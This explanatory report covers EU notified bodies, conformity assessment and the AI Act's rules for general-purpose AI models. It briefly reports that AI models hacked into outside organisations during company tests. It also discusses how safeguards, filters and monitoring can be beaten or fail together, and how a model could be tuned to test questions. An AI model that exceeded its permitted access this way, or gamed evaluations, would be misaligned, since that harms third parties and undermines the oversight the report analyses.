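# Third-party conformity assessment of general-purpose AI models by notified bodies

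## Conformity assessment and notified bodies: the basic terms

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, system or process meets stated requirements. In the European Union, many manufacturers do this themselves. For some products, the law also involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, and notified to the European Commission, to assess such products before they go on sale. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives notified bodies a role in assessing some high-risk AI systems, but not general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Providers of these models don't need a notified-body certificate to release them, and the Commission supervises the providers directly. Certification of these models by notified bodies is therefore hypothetical, but it would draw on long-established, well-documented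 procedures already used for toys, lifts and medical devices.

### How the EU regulates product safety

Most of this system follows the New Legislative Framework, a template from 2008. The European Commission (2025) counts 30 EU legal acts as aligned with it. Its core is *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a set of model clauses. Legislators have made a political commitment to copy these clauses into the law for each kind of product, but they may depart from them if they give reasons. The Decision itself puts no duties on manufacturers. A toy maker, for example, must follow the toy law, which is much like the lift law because both draw on the same clauses.

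The method starts with essential requirements, in which legislators state the result a product must achieve and, where they can, leave out technical detail. For a pressure cooker, an essential requirement might be that the pot withstands the pressure reached in use. Engineers decide how thick the steel must be and how to test it.

Engineers answer such questions in harmonised standards, which the European standardisation bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another solution must describe it in the technical documentation and show that it meets the essential requirement. Under the Decision, legislators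 are therefore to word essential requirements precisely enough that someone can assess a product against them even where no standard exists.

Missing standards are a common problem. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standards system drew attention to slow delivery. As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, an idea industry groups dislike. A political deal of 9 June 2026 covers two bills that would extend this power to more product laws. Under the deal, the Commission would have to ask the standardisation bodies before acting, except as a last resort, and the power would lapse after 48 months.

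Once the requirements are settled, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation (design, risk analysis, test reports), carries out the assessment procedure that the product's law prescribes, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Signing makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's compliance, regardless of who else has assessed it. The manufacturer affixes the mark itself, though buyers easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, calls the mark a "key indicator (but not a test)" of conformity. A notified body's number follows the mark only if that body had a role in controlling production. If a notified body has examined a cooker's design but the manufacturer alone controls its production, the cooker carries the same CE mark, without a number, as a product that no third party has assessed.

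Market surveillance is the last stage, in which national authorities check products already on sale. They can demand corrections or have a product withdrawn or recalled, even when it complies with every rule but still endangers people. In practice they check a very small share of what is sold. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and a Commission report rates market surveillance as "insufficient". Customs checks fell over two years from 203 to 82 per million imports, because the number of parcels grew so fast. In 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronics on four large online marketplaces and found that 55% broke the rules. Laboratories found 84% of the products they tested to be dangerous. Authorities had picked these products because they seemed risky, so the rates don't apply to the whole market. Still,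 with so few checks after products go on sale, safety depends heavily on the checks made before.

### Who assesses, and what assessors do

Practitioners classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the manufacturer checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product checks it, as when a department store sends its own staff to a cookware factory before placing an order. A third-party assessor is independent of both manufacturer and customer. Notified bodies are third parties by definition. The Decision bars them and their assessment staff from being the designer, manufacturer, supplier, installer, purchaser, owner, user or maintainer of the products they assess.

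Some procedures in the Decision also allow a manufacturer to use an accredited in-house body, a separate unit of the same company that takes no part in designing, making or selling the product. An outside body has checked the unit's competence, but the unit is still part of the company whose product it tests, and no member state notifies it.

The activities themselves have names that everyday speech runs together:

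- Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure, such as the pressure at which the cooker's safety valve opens.
- Inspection is the examination of a particular item or design, often with a good deal of professional judgement. An inspector looks over the cooker and its drawings and decides whether the lid lock is sound.
- An audit gathers evidence about how an organisation works and compares it with what the organisation is supposed to do. An auditor at the cooker factory wants to know whether staff calibrate the gauges on schedule and what they do with pots that fail.
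- Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. It normally rests on some mixture of the other three.
- Accreditation applies to the assessor. A national accreditation body formally attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a defined scope of work.

A laboratory can test a product without issuing a certificate, and a certifier can base a certificate on a factory audit without testing any products. What a reader can infer from a certificate depends heavily on whether the certifier relied on tests or an audit.

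### From the accreditation body to the manufacturer

Notified bodies are subject to two layers of public control. The lower layer is accreditation, which Ashton describes as control carried out "in the public domain and not as a commercial activity". The upper layer is the national notifying authority, which assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies.

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It lists the activities, procedures and products for which it claims competence, and attaches its accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is the preferred evidence under the Decision, but a state may verify competence by other means if it gives the Commission and the other member states the supporting documents. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states.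 The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page by the German network regulator, explains that the term "notified body" comes from this step. The Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the candidate has no accreditation. If nobody objects, the body may start work. It receives an identification number from the Commission and appears on a public list with the activities for which it was notified.

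Once notified, a body may serve clients anywhere in the EU. The manufacturer chooses the body and, for the main certification procedures, must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one. If the body finds that a requirement has not been met, it must demand corrections and withhold the certificate. If the product later stops complying, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The notifying authority can likewise restrict, suspend or withdraw the notification of a body that no longer meets the conditions, and the Commission must investigate when it has doubts about a body's competence.

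In 2008 the legislators wrote in the preamble of the Decision that the existing criteria had not been enough to ensure uniformly high performance among notified bodies, and they tightened them. In 2025 the European Commission cited the "inadequate practices of notified bodies" as a reason to revise the framework. Ashton expected the Commission's proposal in September 2026, as part of a package called the European product act. On 5 October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which is the association of German testing companies and so hardly neutral, still described the reform as forthcoming and called for an EU product compliance agency.

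### The modules

The Decision sets out a range of assessment procedures, called modules, from the least to the most stringent. Legislators writing the law for a product choose among them according to the type of product and the risk it poses. Where they make a third party compulsory, they are also to consider the manufacturer's need for a choice between product certification and approval of its quality system. The table describes the four modules that matter most here, using a pressure cooker to show what each would involve. The example is only an illustration, since the law on pressure equipment determines which modules a real manufacturer can use.

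| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does | For a pressure cooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Compiles the documentation, controls production and declares conformity alone | Nothing | The maker tests its own cookers and files the results |
| B: type examination | Submits the design documentation and, in most variants, specimens | Examines the design, tests any specimens, and issues or refuses a certificate for the type | The body studies the drawings and tests a sample cooker |
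| D: production quality assurance | Runs an approved quality system for production and final testing | Audits that system, visits the factory, returns periodically and may come unannounced | The body checks how the factory keeps each cooker identical to the approved type |
| H: full quality assurance | Runs an approved quality system that covers design as well | Conducts the same audits and visits, with access to design sites and records | The body assesses how the firm designs, makes and tests its cookers |

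Module B establishes that a design is acceptable, but not that the factory builds to that design, so legislators pair it with a module for the production phase. This can be module D or module C; in module C, the manufacturer vouches for production by itself. Module B has three levels of rigour: the notified body may examine a specimen of the complete product, the documentation plus specimens of critical parts, or the documentation alone. In the last case, it can issue a type-examination certificate without ever handling the product.

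Under module H, the notified body approves the firm's quality management system, the documented rules by which the firm designs, tests and monitors its products. The body reviews the technical documentation for one model in each product category, mainly to check whether the firm can identify the legal requirements and run the right tests. It need not examine every design, but legislators can add a design examination by choosing a stricter variant, module H1. At least one member of the audit team must have experience as an assessor in the product technology concerned.

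The holder of a type-examination certificate must report any modification that may affect conformity, and the modification needs additional approval. The notified body must keep up with the state of the art and tell the manufacturer if the approved type may no longer comply. Under module G, in which a notified body verifies a single item, the body decides which tests are appropriate when no standard specifies them.

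### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act adapts this structure to software. Its basic unit is the AI system, a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A high-risk AI system is one that falls under the Act's detailed requirements because it is tied to a regulated product or has a use the Act lists. The provider, roughly equivalent to the manufacturer in older product law, is the person or organisation that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

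A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different AI systems. The model is a component of the system that people use. One company's language model may be part of a chatbot, a tool for sifting job applications and a programming assistant, each with a different provider. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that the most capable or far-reaching of these models could cause and that could spread through everything built on them. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties.

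Training a large language model starts from a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A program has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and adjusts the weights each time to make that prediction slightly better. Later rounds reinforce the answers that people or other programs rate highly. Engineers write the training program but don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so an assessor has no equivalent of the cooker's drawings in which to look up what the model will do.

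Where the AI Act does use notified bodies, it attaches them to systems. Article 43, which AESIA reproduces as it stood in December 2025, sends high-risk systems down different routes:

- For the biometric systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control, much like module A, and assessment by a notified body. Without such standards, or the Commission's common specifications in their place, the notified body is compulsory. It assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, a combination close to module H1.
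- For every other use on that list, the provider follows internal control and no notified body takes part. The Commission may change this by delegated act, after weighing how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.
- For AI in products that already have their own safety law, the procedure in that law applies, and the AI requirements become part of it.

The Bundesnetzagentur therefore overstates the requirement when it writes that notified bodies must be involved whenever an AI system counts as high-risk. None of these routes applies to a general-purpose model on its own. If a manufacturer built such a model into a smart insulin pump, which AESIA uses as an example of a high-risk system, the notified body's certificate would cover the pump.

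## What EU law now requires for general-purpose models

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without prior approval. It must document the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask for the documents and examine the model. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company or have the model withdrawn.

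Most of these rules date from 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of the articles that apply when a model becomes part of a high-risk system. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

### The duties of model providers

Article 53, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content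 it used for training. Providers that release a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

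Article 55 doesn't specify who performs the evaluation, so a company whose own staff run every test can comply. In product safety, this is called first-party assessment, and a regulator may or may not check it later.

The Act applies part of the product safety method to models but leaves out the notified body, its certificate and the CE mark. Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to providers that follow a harmonised standard for models, and the Commission can also write common specifications for models. Until a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

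### The Code of Practice and external evaluators

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing it. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council said that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give those who follow them no presumption of conformity.

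Under the Code's safety and security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, signatories commit to having adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Article 55 doesn't require this external testing. A signatory may skip it if, for the risk in question, the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. A signatory may also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call, and couldn't appoint one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Once the model is on the market, signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of external evaluators free access to it, as part of monitoring its risks.

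Providers that look for an evaluator and can't find one are excepted, so a shortage of evaluators can't hold up a release. The evaluator has little in common with a notified body except that it is outside the company. The provider finds and appoints it, and no public authority has to designate it first. The provider uses the evaluator's findings in deciding whether to release the model, and nobody else has to approve that decision.

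### Where the Act does use notified bodies

Article 34 requires notified bodies to verify high-risk AI systems using the procedures in Article 43, but gives them no task concerning models. The July 2026 amendments kept their role small across the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows that biometrics is the only one of the annex's eight headings that can involve a notified body. Providers assess their own systems under the other seven, which include education, employment and law enforcement.

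*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) criticised this design because the providers of nearly all listed systems would assess themselves. The draft reserved notified bodies for biometric identification, and even there providers could assess themselves once they had standards to follow.

The core of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's criticism still holds, since seven of the eight headings still rely on self-assessment. The biometrics heading now covers emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as well as remote identification. The standards that would let biometric providers avoid a notified body are late. If they are still missing when the rules begin to apply, a notified body will be compulsory for every system under that heading, unless the Commission adopts common specifications instead. General-purpose models,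 which the 2021 draft didn't cover, now have their own chapter. The criticism applies more strongly to that chapter because it contains no third-party assessment.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus also cited delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. So the AI Act doesn't yet oblige any provider to obtain a certificate, even in the areas it assigns to notified bodies.

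Bodies already notified under the older product laws may assess the AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act, provided that their existing notification included a check of certain requirements on independence and competence. But they must still apply for the separate designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. This arrangement no longer covers machinery, and the Commission is to add AI requirements to the machinery law instead.

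### How the Commission can evaluate a model

Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, calls the Act as a whole a "hybrid enforcement model" because member states share the enforcement of its other rules.

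The AI Office reviews documents before it tests a model. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model to assess compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. In both cases, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

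Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models but does not require it to evaluate any particular one. Providers need not wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and they receive no certificate if an evaluation finds no problems. If it does find problems, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to mitigate the risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

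For access to a model, the Act itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. By itself, it gives only this kind of access, known as black-box access. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission may also demand the model's weights, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone is interacting with it, which amounts to white-box access. The demand may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the wording doesn't limit it to that.

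The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot meet the request with a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and might adjust the model to them.

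**Independence.** The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- any contracts the expert has held, during the preceding 12 months or longer, with the company whose model is under evaluation or with other providers
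- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission

These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies a candidate. This flexibility may be hard to avoid. People who can test the most capable models often learned how by working with the companies that build them, so a strict ban on recent contracts could leave few candidates. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and remain independent throughout. A provider can object to an expert in a reasoned submission, but the objection can justify ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

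The Commission's ordinary route for selecting people is a public call for expressions of interest with published criteria. It may use the call to draw up a standing list and later appoint people from it without a further procedure. It can also use a procedure under the EU's financial rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The Commission's 2025 rules for the panel already require its members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

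These criteria do not exclude notified bodies, so one that met them could in principle examine a model for the Commission. It would act as an appointed expert and would have no certificate to issue.

The Implementing Regulation also gives a provider facing a possible fine at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This power is the closest the rules for models come to a check before sale, but the Commission has to take the initiative and must already have found signs of a breach.

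### A general-purpose model inside a high-risk system

The distinction between models and systems is harder to maintain when one company's model is part of another company's high-risk product. Suppose an insulin pump maker uses a large AI company's language model to help set the dose. The notified body for the pump must assess the AI as part of the device, and the pump maker is responsible for its compliance, but the AI company has most of the information about the model.

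Article 25(4) requires the pump maker and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the pump maker needs to comply fully. Since July 2026 the article has expressly covered suppliers of AI models, and breaches can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download would sign such an agreement with each user who builds a high-risk system.

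The agreement binds the two companies and gives the notified body no claim against the AI company. Annex VII, which sets out the notified body's procedure, allows it access to a system's trained model in some circumstances, but the body addresses the request to the pump maker. Its access may therefore depend on what the pump maker negotiated. Article 25 is also among the postponed high-risk rules. Until they apply, the pump maker can rely on the documentation that Article 53 entitles it to. If it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

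Article 25(2) applies when someone else adapts a finished AI system for a high-risk use, for example when a hospital adapts a general chatbot to sort emergency patients. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted technical access. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could be enough.

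A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI for which it holds a designation. The Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, which lists 22 codes that define a designation's scope. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to the underlying technology. Code AIH 0301 covers "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". To assess a medical pump that uses generative AI, a body would presumably need both AIH 0301 and AIP 0111, the code for medical devices.

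No code covers a general-purpose model by itself. The list also has a code for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". AI agents carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, and most run on general-purpose models, so it isn't obvious which of the two codes a body would need to assess an agent. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

Under Article 75, as amended, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. It is also the only supervisor of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The exceptions for systems built on in-house models include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

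The Commission's 2025 proposal would also have made the Commission responsible for assessing such systems before sale, where they are high-risk and need a third-party assessment. The final law keeps this responsibility, which the new Article 75(1e) gives to the AI Office. The article also provides that the Commission "shall entrust" the tests or assessments to notified bodies, "in which case the notified body shall act on behalf of the Commission". "In which case" would suit an option better than an obligation, but on a plain reading the Commission must use notified bodies. The Commission may withdraw the task from a notified body that performs inadequately.

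A provider usually picks its notified body, but here it applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a body. The provider pays that body directly.

Very few systems will follow this route. The exceptions for systems built on in-house models include AI in regulated products, where notified bodies do most of their work. Systems under seven of the eight headings in Annex III need no third-party assessment, so that leaves essentially only biometric systems. The table shows how the Act would treat five products from an imaginary company that develops a general-purpose model, once the high-risk rules apply.

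| Product | Who must check it before release | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, offered through an API | The company | The AI Office |
| Another firm's insulin pump that contains the model | A notified body, under the medical devices law | National authorities |
| Another firm's tool for sifting job applications, built on the model | That firm | National authorities |
| The company's own tool for sifting job applications | The company | The AI Office |
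| The company's own system for recognising callers' emotions | A notified body acting for the Commission, unless the company has fully applied standards and assesses itself | The AI Office |

The AI Office has some stronger powers over a company's AI systems than over its models. For systems under Article 75, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The articles on models let it request information and access, but do not provide for searches of premises. The difference may matter less in practice, since a chatbot is a system that is often built on the same company's model.

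### How the legislators arrived at this division

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use, which left no obvious place for models with no specific intended use. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems, with providers assessing their own compliance.

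The European Parliament's June 2023 position covered "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. It would have required providers to reduce foreseeable risks and reach suitable levels of safety, predictability and cybersecurity, assessed by methods such as model evaluation with independent experts. Of the institutions' negotiating positions, this came closest to outside assessment of models, but it didn't assign the assessment to notified bodies or make release depend on the experts' approval.

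That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 gave all providers documentation duties and put heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. As a concession to the reluctant governments, it let providers use codes of practice as a flexible way to meet these duties. It also made the new AI Office responsible for supervision. The law no longer required providers to use independent experts, but Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint them, and the voluntary Code later included a role for them.

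The Parliament and Council extended the AI Office's powers over AI systems in 2026, citing the need for coherent supervision and the reach and impact of systems linked to general-purpose models. These reasons also apply to the models themselves, since it is awkward for 27 national authorities to supervise a company that sells one model across the whole EU. They explain why a public supervisor should be central, but they don't rule out independent assessors working under it.

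### Enforcement in December 2026

Model providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. The Commission presented the change as gradual. The AI Office had already been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it still prefers to try these first. If the dialogues aren't sufficient, it can use its formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

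Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was gaining 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee a specific amount.

The first major test of these powers came from accidents during companies' own testing. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Days later, just before enforcement began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, Fortune reported. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models ("EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies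 as soon as that month (relayed by Reuters, December 2026).

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and some lawyers argue that this exempts a company's testing of its models from the Act. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, and its duty to report serious incidents contains no exception for tests. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a prototype that the company hadn't released in any form, and much weaker for further testing of a model already on sale.

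## What a certificate for a model would certify

A certificate needs a definite object and a definite requirement. For a pressure cooker, a notified body can certify that cookers built to a particular design withstand a particular pressure. For a general-purpose model, neither the object nor the requirement is obvious. The AI Act defines conformity assessment only for the requirements on high-risk systems. Its duties for models are mostly things the provider must do, and it sets no maximum level of dangerous capability for a model or maximum amount of risk for a provider. A notified body asked to certify a model against the Act could check whether the provider had fulfilled its duties, but would have no legal limit to measure the model against.

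Someone would therefore have to decide what the certificate would certify. The main options are a property of the model itself, the provider's process for managing risk, and the provider's documented argument that the model is safe enough. The AI Act provides for none of these certificates, so the sample wordings in this section are invented.

### Why intended purpose is a poor guide

In product law, products are usually judged against their purpose. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Other definitions build on this one. Performance is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from people's predictable behaviour.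 An unplanned change of purpose counts as a substantial modification. The European Commission's request for AI standards also says that the high-risk requirements apply in light of the intended purpose.

These definitions concern AI systems. The Act gives a general-purpose model no purpose of its own.

Suppose three firms build on the same model. A publisher makes a maths tutor for thirteen-year-olds, a software company runs a coding agent that writes and executes programs with little supervision, and a chain of clinics offers a medical adviser. A tutor that gets one problem in fifty wrong is a nuisance that a teacher can correct, but an adviser that gets one dose in fifty wrong may kill a patient. The coding agent's serious mistakes are actions, such as deleting a customer's database.

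Good behaviour also differs from product to product. A tutoring product should often hold back the answer so that the pupil can find it, but doing so would be a serious fault in a product that advises nurses. The nurses' product must be able to identify which drugs are lethal together, while the tutor's publisher would prefer that pupils couldn't ask about this. An assessor would need to know which product the model was being used in before reporting its error rate or judging whether it behaves well.

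The provider could try to get around this by declaring a purpose. A purpose such as "general assistance" is too broad to test. "Not for medical use" is narrower, but people will ask a chatbot about their symptoms even if the terms of use prohibit it. Excluding risky uses in the declared purpose would make the model easier to certify without changing what people do with it.

Product law already covers some general-purpose goods. A laptop maker must show that the machine won't electrocute its user or disrupt radio signals, but doesn't need a certificate for uses such as bookkeeping. The hazards it must address are present whatever the owner uses the laptop for. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is systemic risk, which depends on a model's high-impact capabilities rather than a particular use. A model certificate based on the same approach would cover hazards that the model brings into every product,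 such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The risk of a medical product recommending wrong doses would be covered by that product's own certificate. The comparison with laptops is limited because a model's abilities depend partly on what each customer adds. For example, the same model can do far more damage as a coding agent with access to a company's servers than as a maths tutor.

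### A property of the model

A certificate about the model itself might read:

> "From 1 to 21 March 2027, we tested version 4.1 with its safeguards switched off. It scored below 20% on the biology test named in the requirement."

A test result is enough to show that a model scored below 20%. For a certificate saying so to be useful, the assessor also needs grounds for thinking that the score was close to the model's best and that a model scoring below 20% would be of little help to someone making a weapon. The first depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's strongest performance, and the second is a matter of expert judgement.

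There is little agreement on which tests to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that providers' biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two certificates with the same wording could therefore be based on quite different tests. A legal requirement would have to specify the test as well as the score, but companies could then train their models to do well on a fixed, published test.

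A dangerous model could pass because the tester lacked the time or skill to elicit its full capabilities. It could perform poorly on its own but well once a customer connects it to specialist software. It could also be harmless in biology but very good at hacking, which this certificate doesn't cover.

The most capable models may be unable to get such a certificate at all. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute research showing that the length of the cybersecurity tasks the best models can complete without human help has been doubling over months. A company that sells a coding agent advertises much the same skill that a hacking threshold would limit. It can't truthfully claim that the agent lacks this capability, so the certificate would have to cover the strength of the agent's safeguards. It might state,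 for example, that skilled testers spent 300 hours trying to make the agent attack a hospital network and failed. That result would no longer show that the safeguards work if someone later found a way around them.

The same plan proposes an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027, that would independently test models' capabilities and providers' safeguards. The Commission says this capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". Providers would receive findings to use in managing risk, but no certificate.

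### The provider's risk management process

A certificate for the process might read:

> "From January to June 2027, the provider operated a risk management process that met the requirements of standard S, and followed it for every model it released."

This resembles module H, in which a notified body approves a manufacturer's quality system, so existing certifiers would find it familiar. Some of the detail is already in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the part of the voluntary Code about who at a company answers for systemic risk. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report includes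 a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, which an auditor could probably use with few changes, but risk culture would be much harder to audit.

An organisation chart can show that someone is responsible for the risk of cyber misuse, but not whether that person has ever stopped a release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural sources, such as charts and board minutes, from three more revealing kinds: procedural sources such as internal reports, operational sources such as staff interviews and message threads, and technical sources such as system logs and tests. A reviewer who sees only structural sources may miss the difference between policy and practice. Employees may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from the release.

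A company could hold every required meeting, read every test report, decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is worth taking, record the decision and release the model, and a certificate of its process would still be accurate. Careful staff can also follow a sound process and underestimate a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure. Similarly, a factory with excellent quality control can make thousands of cookers with the same bad valve. However, a process certificate can remain valid from one version of a model to the next, which is an advantage when companies update their models often.

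### The safety case

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The method comes from safety-critical engineering. Whoever writes the case starts with an overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

For the coding agent, the overall claim might be that its release won't noticeably raise the risk of a serious cyberattack on a hospital. The supporting claims could be:

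- The agent can't carry out such an attack by itself.
- Filters block nearly all users who ask for help with part of an attack.
- Staff would spot and cut off users who get past the filters.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

Behind each claim stands its own evidence, such as capability tests, attempts to beat the filters, monitoring drills or a security audit. The certificate might then read:

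> "We checked the evidence in the provider's safety case for offering version 4.1 to paying customers. We found no unsupported step in its argument about attacks on hospitals."

This partly solves the problem of purpose, because the argument concerns one stated way of releasing the model. It also exposes the argument's assumptions. If the company later published the weights, anyone could run the model without the filters or monitoring, and most of the argument would no longer hold.

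However, the company decides what the argument covers, so an assessor can check every step and still miss a hazard that the company left out. For example, the company's engineers might be running an unfiltered copy of the model on its internal network. Steps that look sound separately can also fail together. If the filters and the monitoring each miss one malicious request in 100, and their misses are independent, about one malicious request in 10,000 gets past both. If the same disguise fools both, one in 100 does. Unless a regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, the company also decides what "noticeably" means.

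A sound safety case comes closest to establishing whether a model can be relied on, and it can draw on both test results and process audits. It is also the hardest of these to assess, because the assessor has to judge a whole argument about how the model will behave in the world and what people will do with it.

### Conformity and safety

A high-risk AI system can comply with the AI Act and still be dangerous. Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a compliant system presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company responsible to remove the risk. For example, a system that gives medical advice might pass every assessment, and doctors might then discover that its advice is dangerous for patients with a rare kidney disease that no standard mentions. The authority could act without proving that the company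 broke a rule or that the notified body made a mistake.

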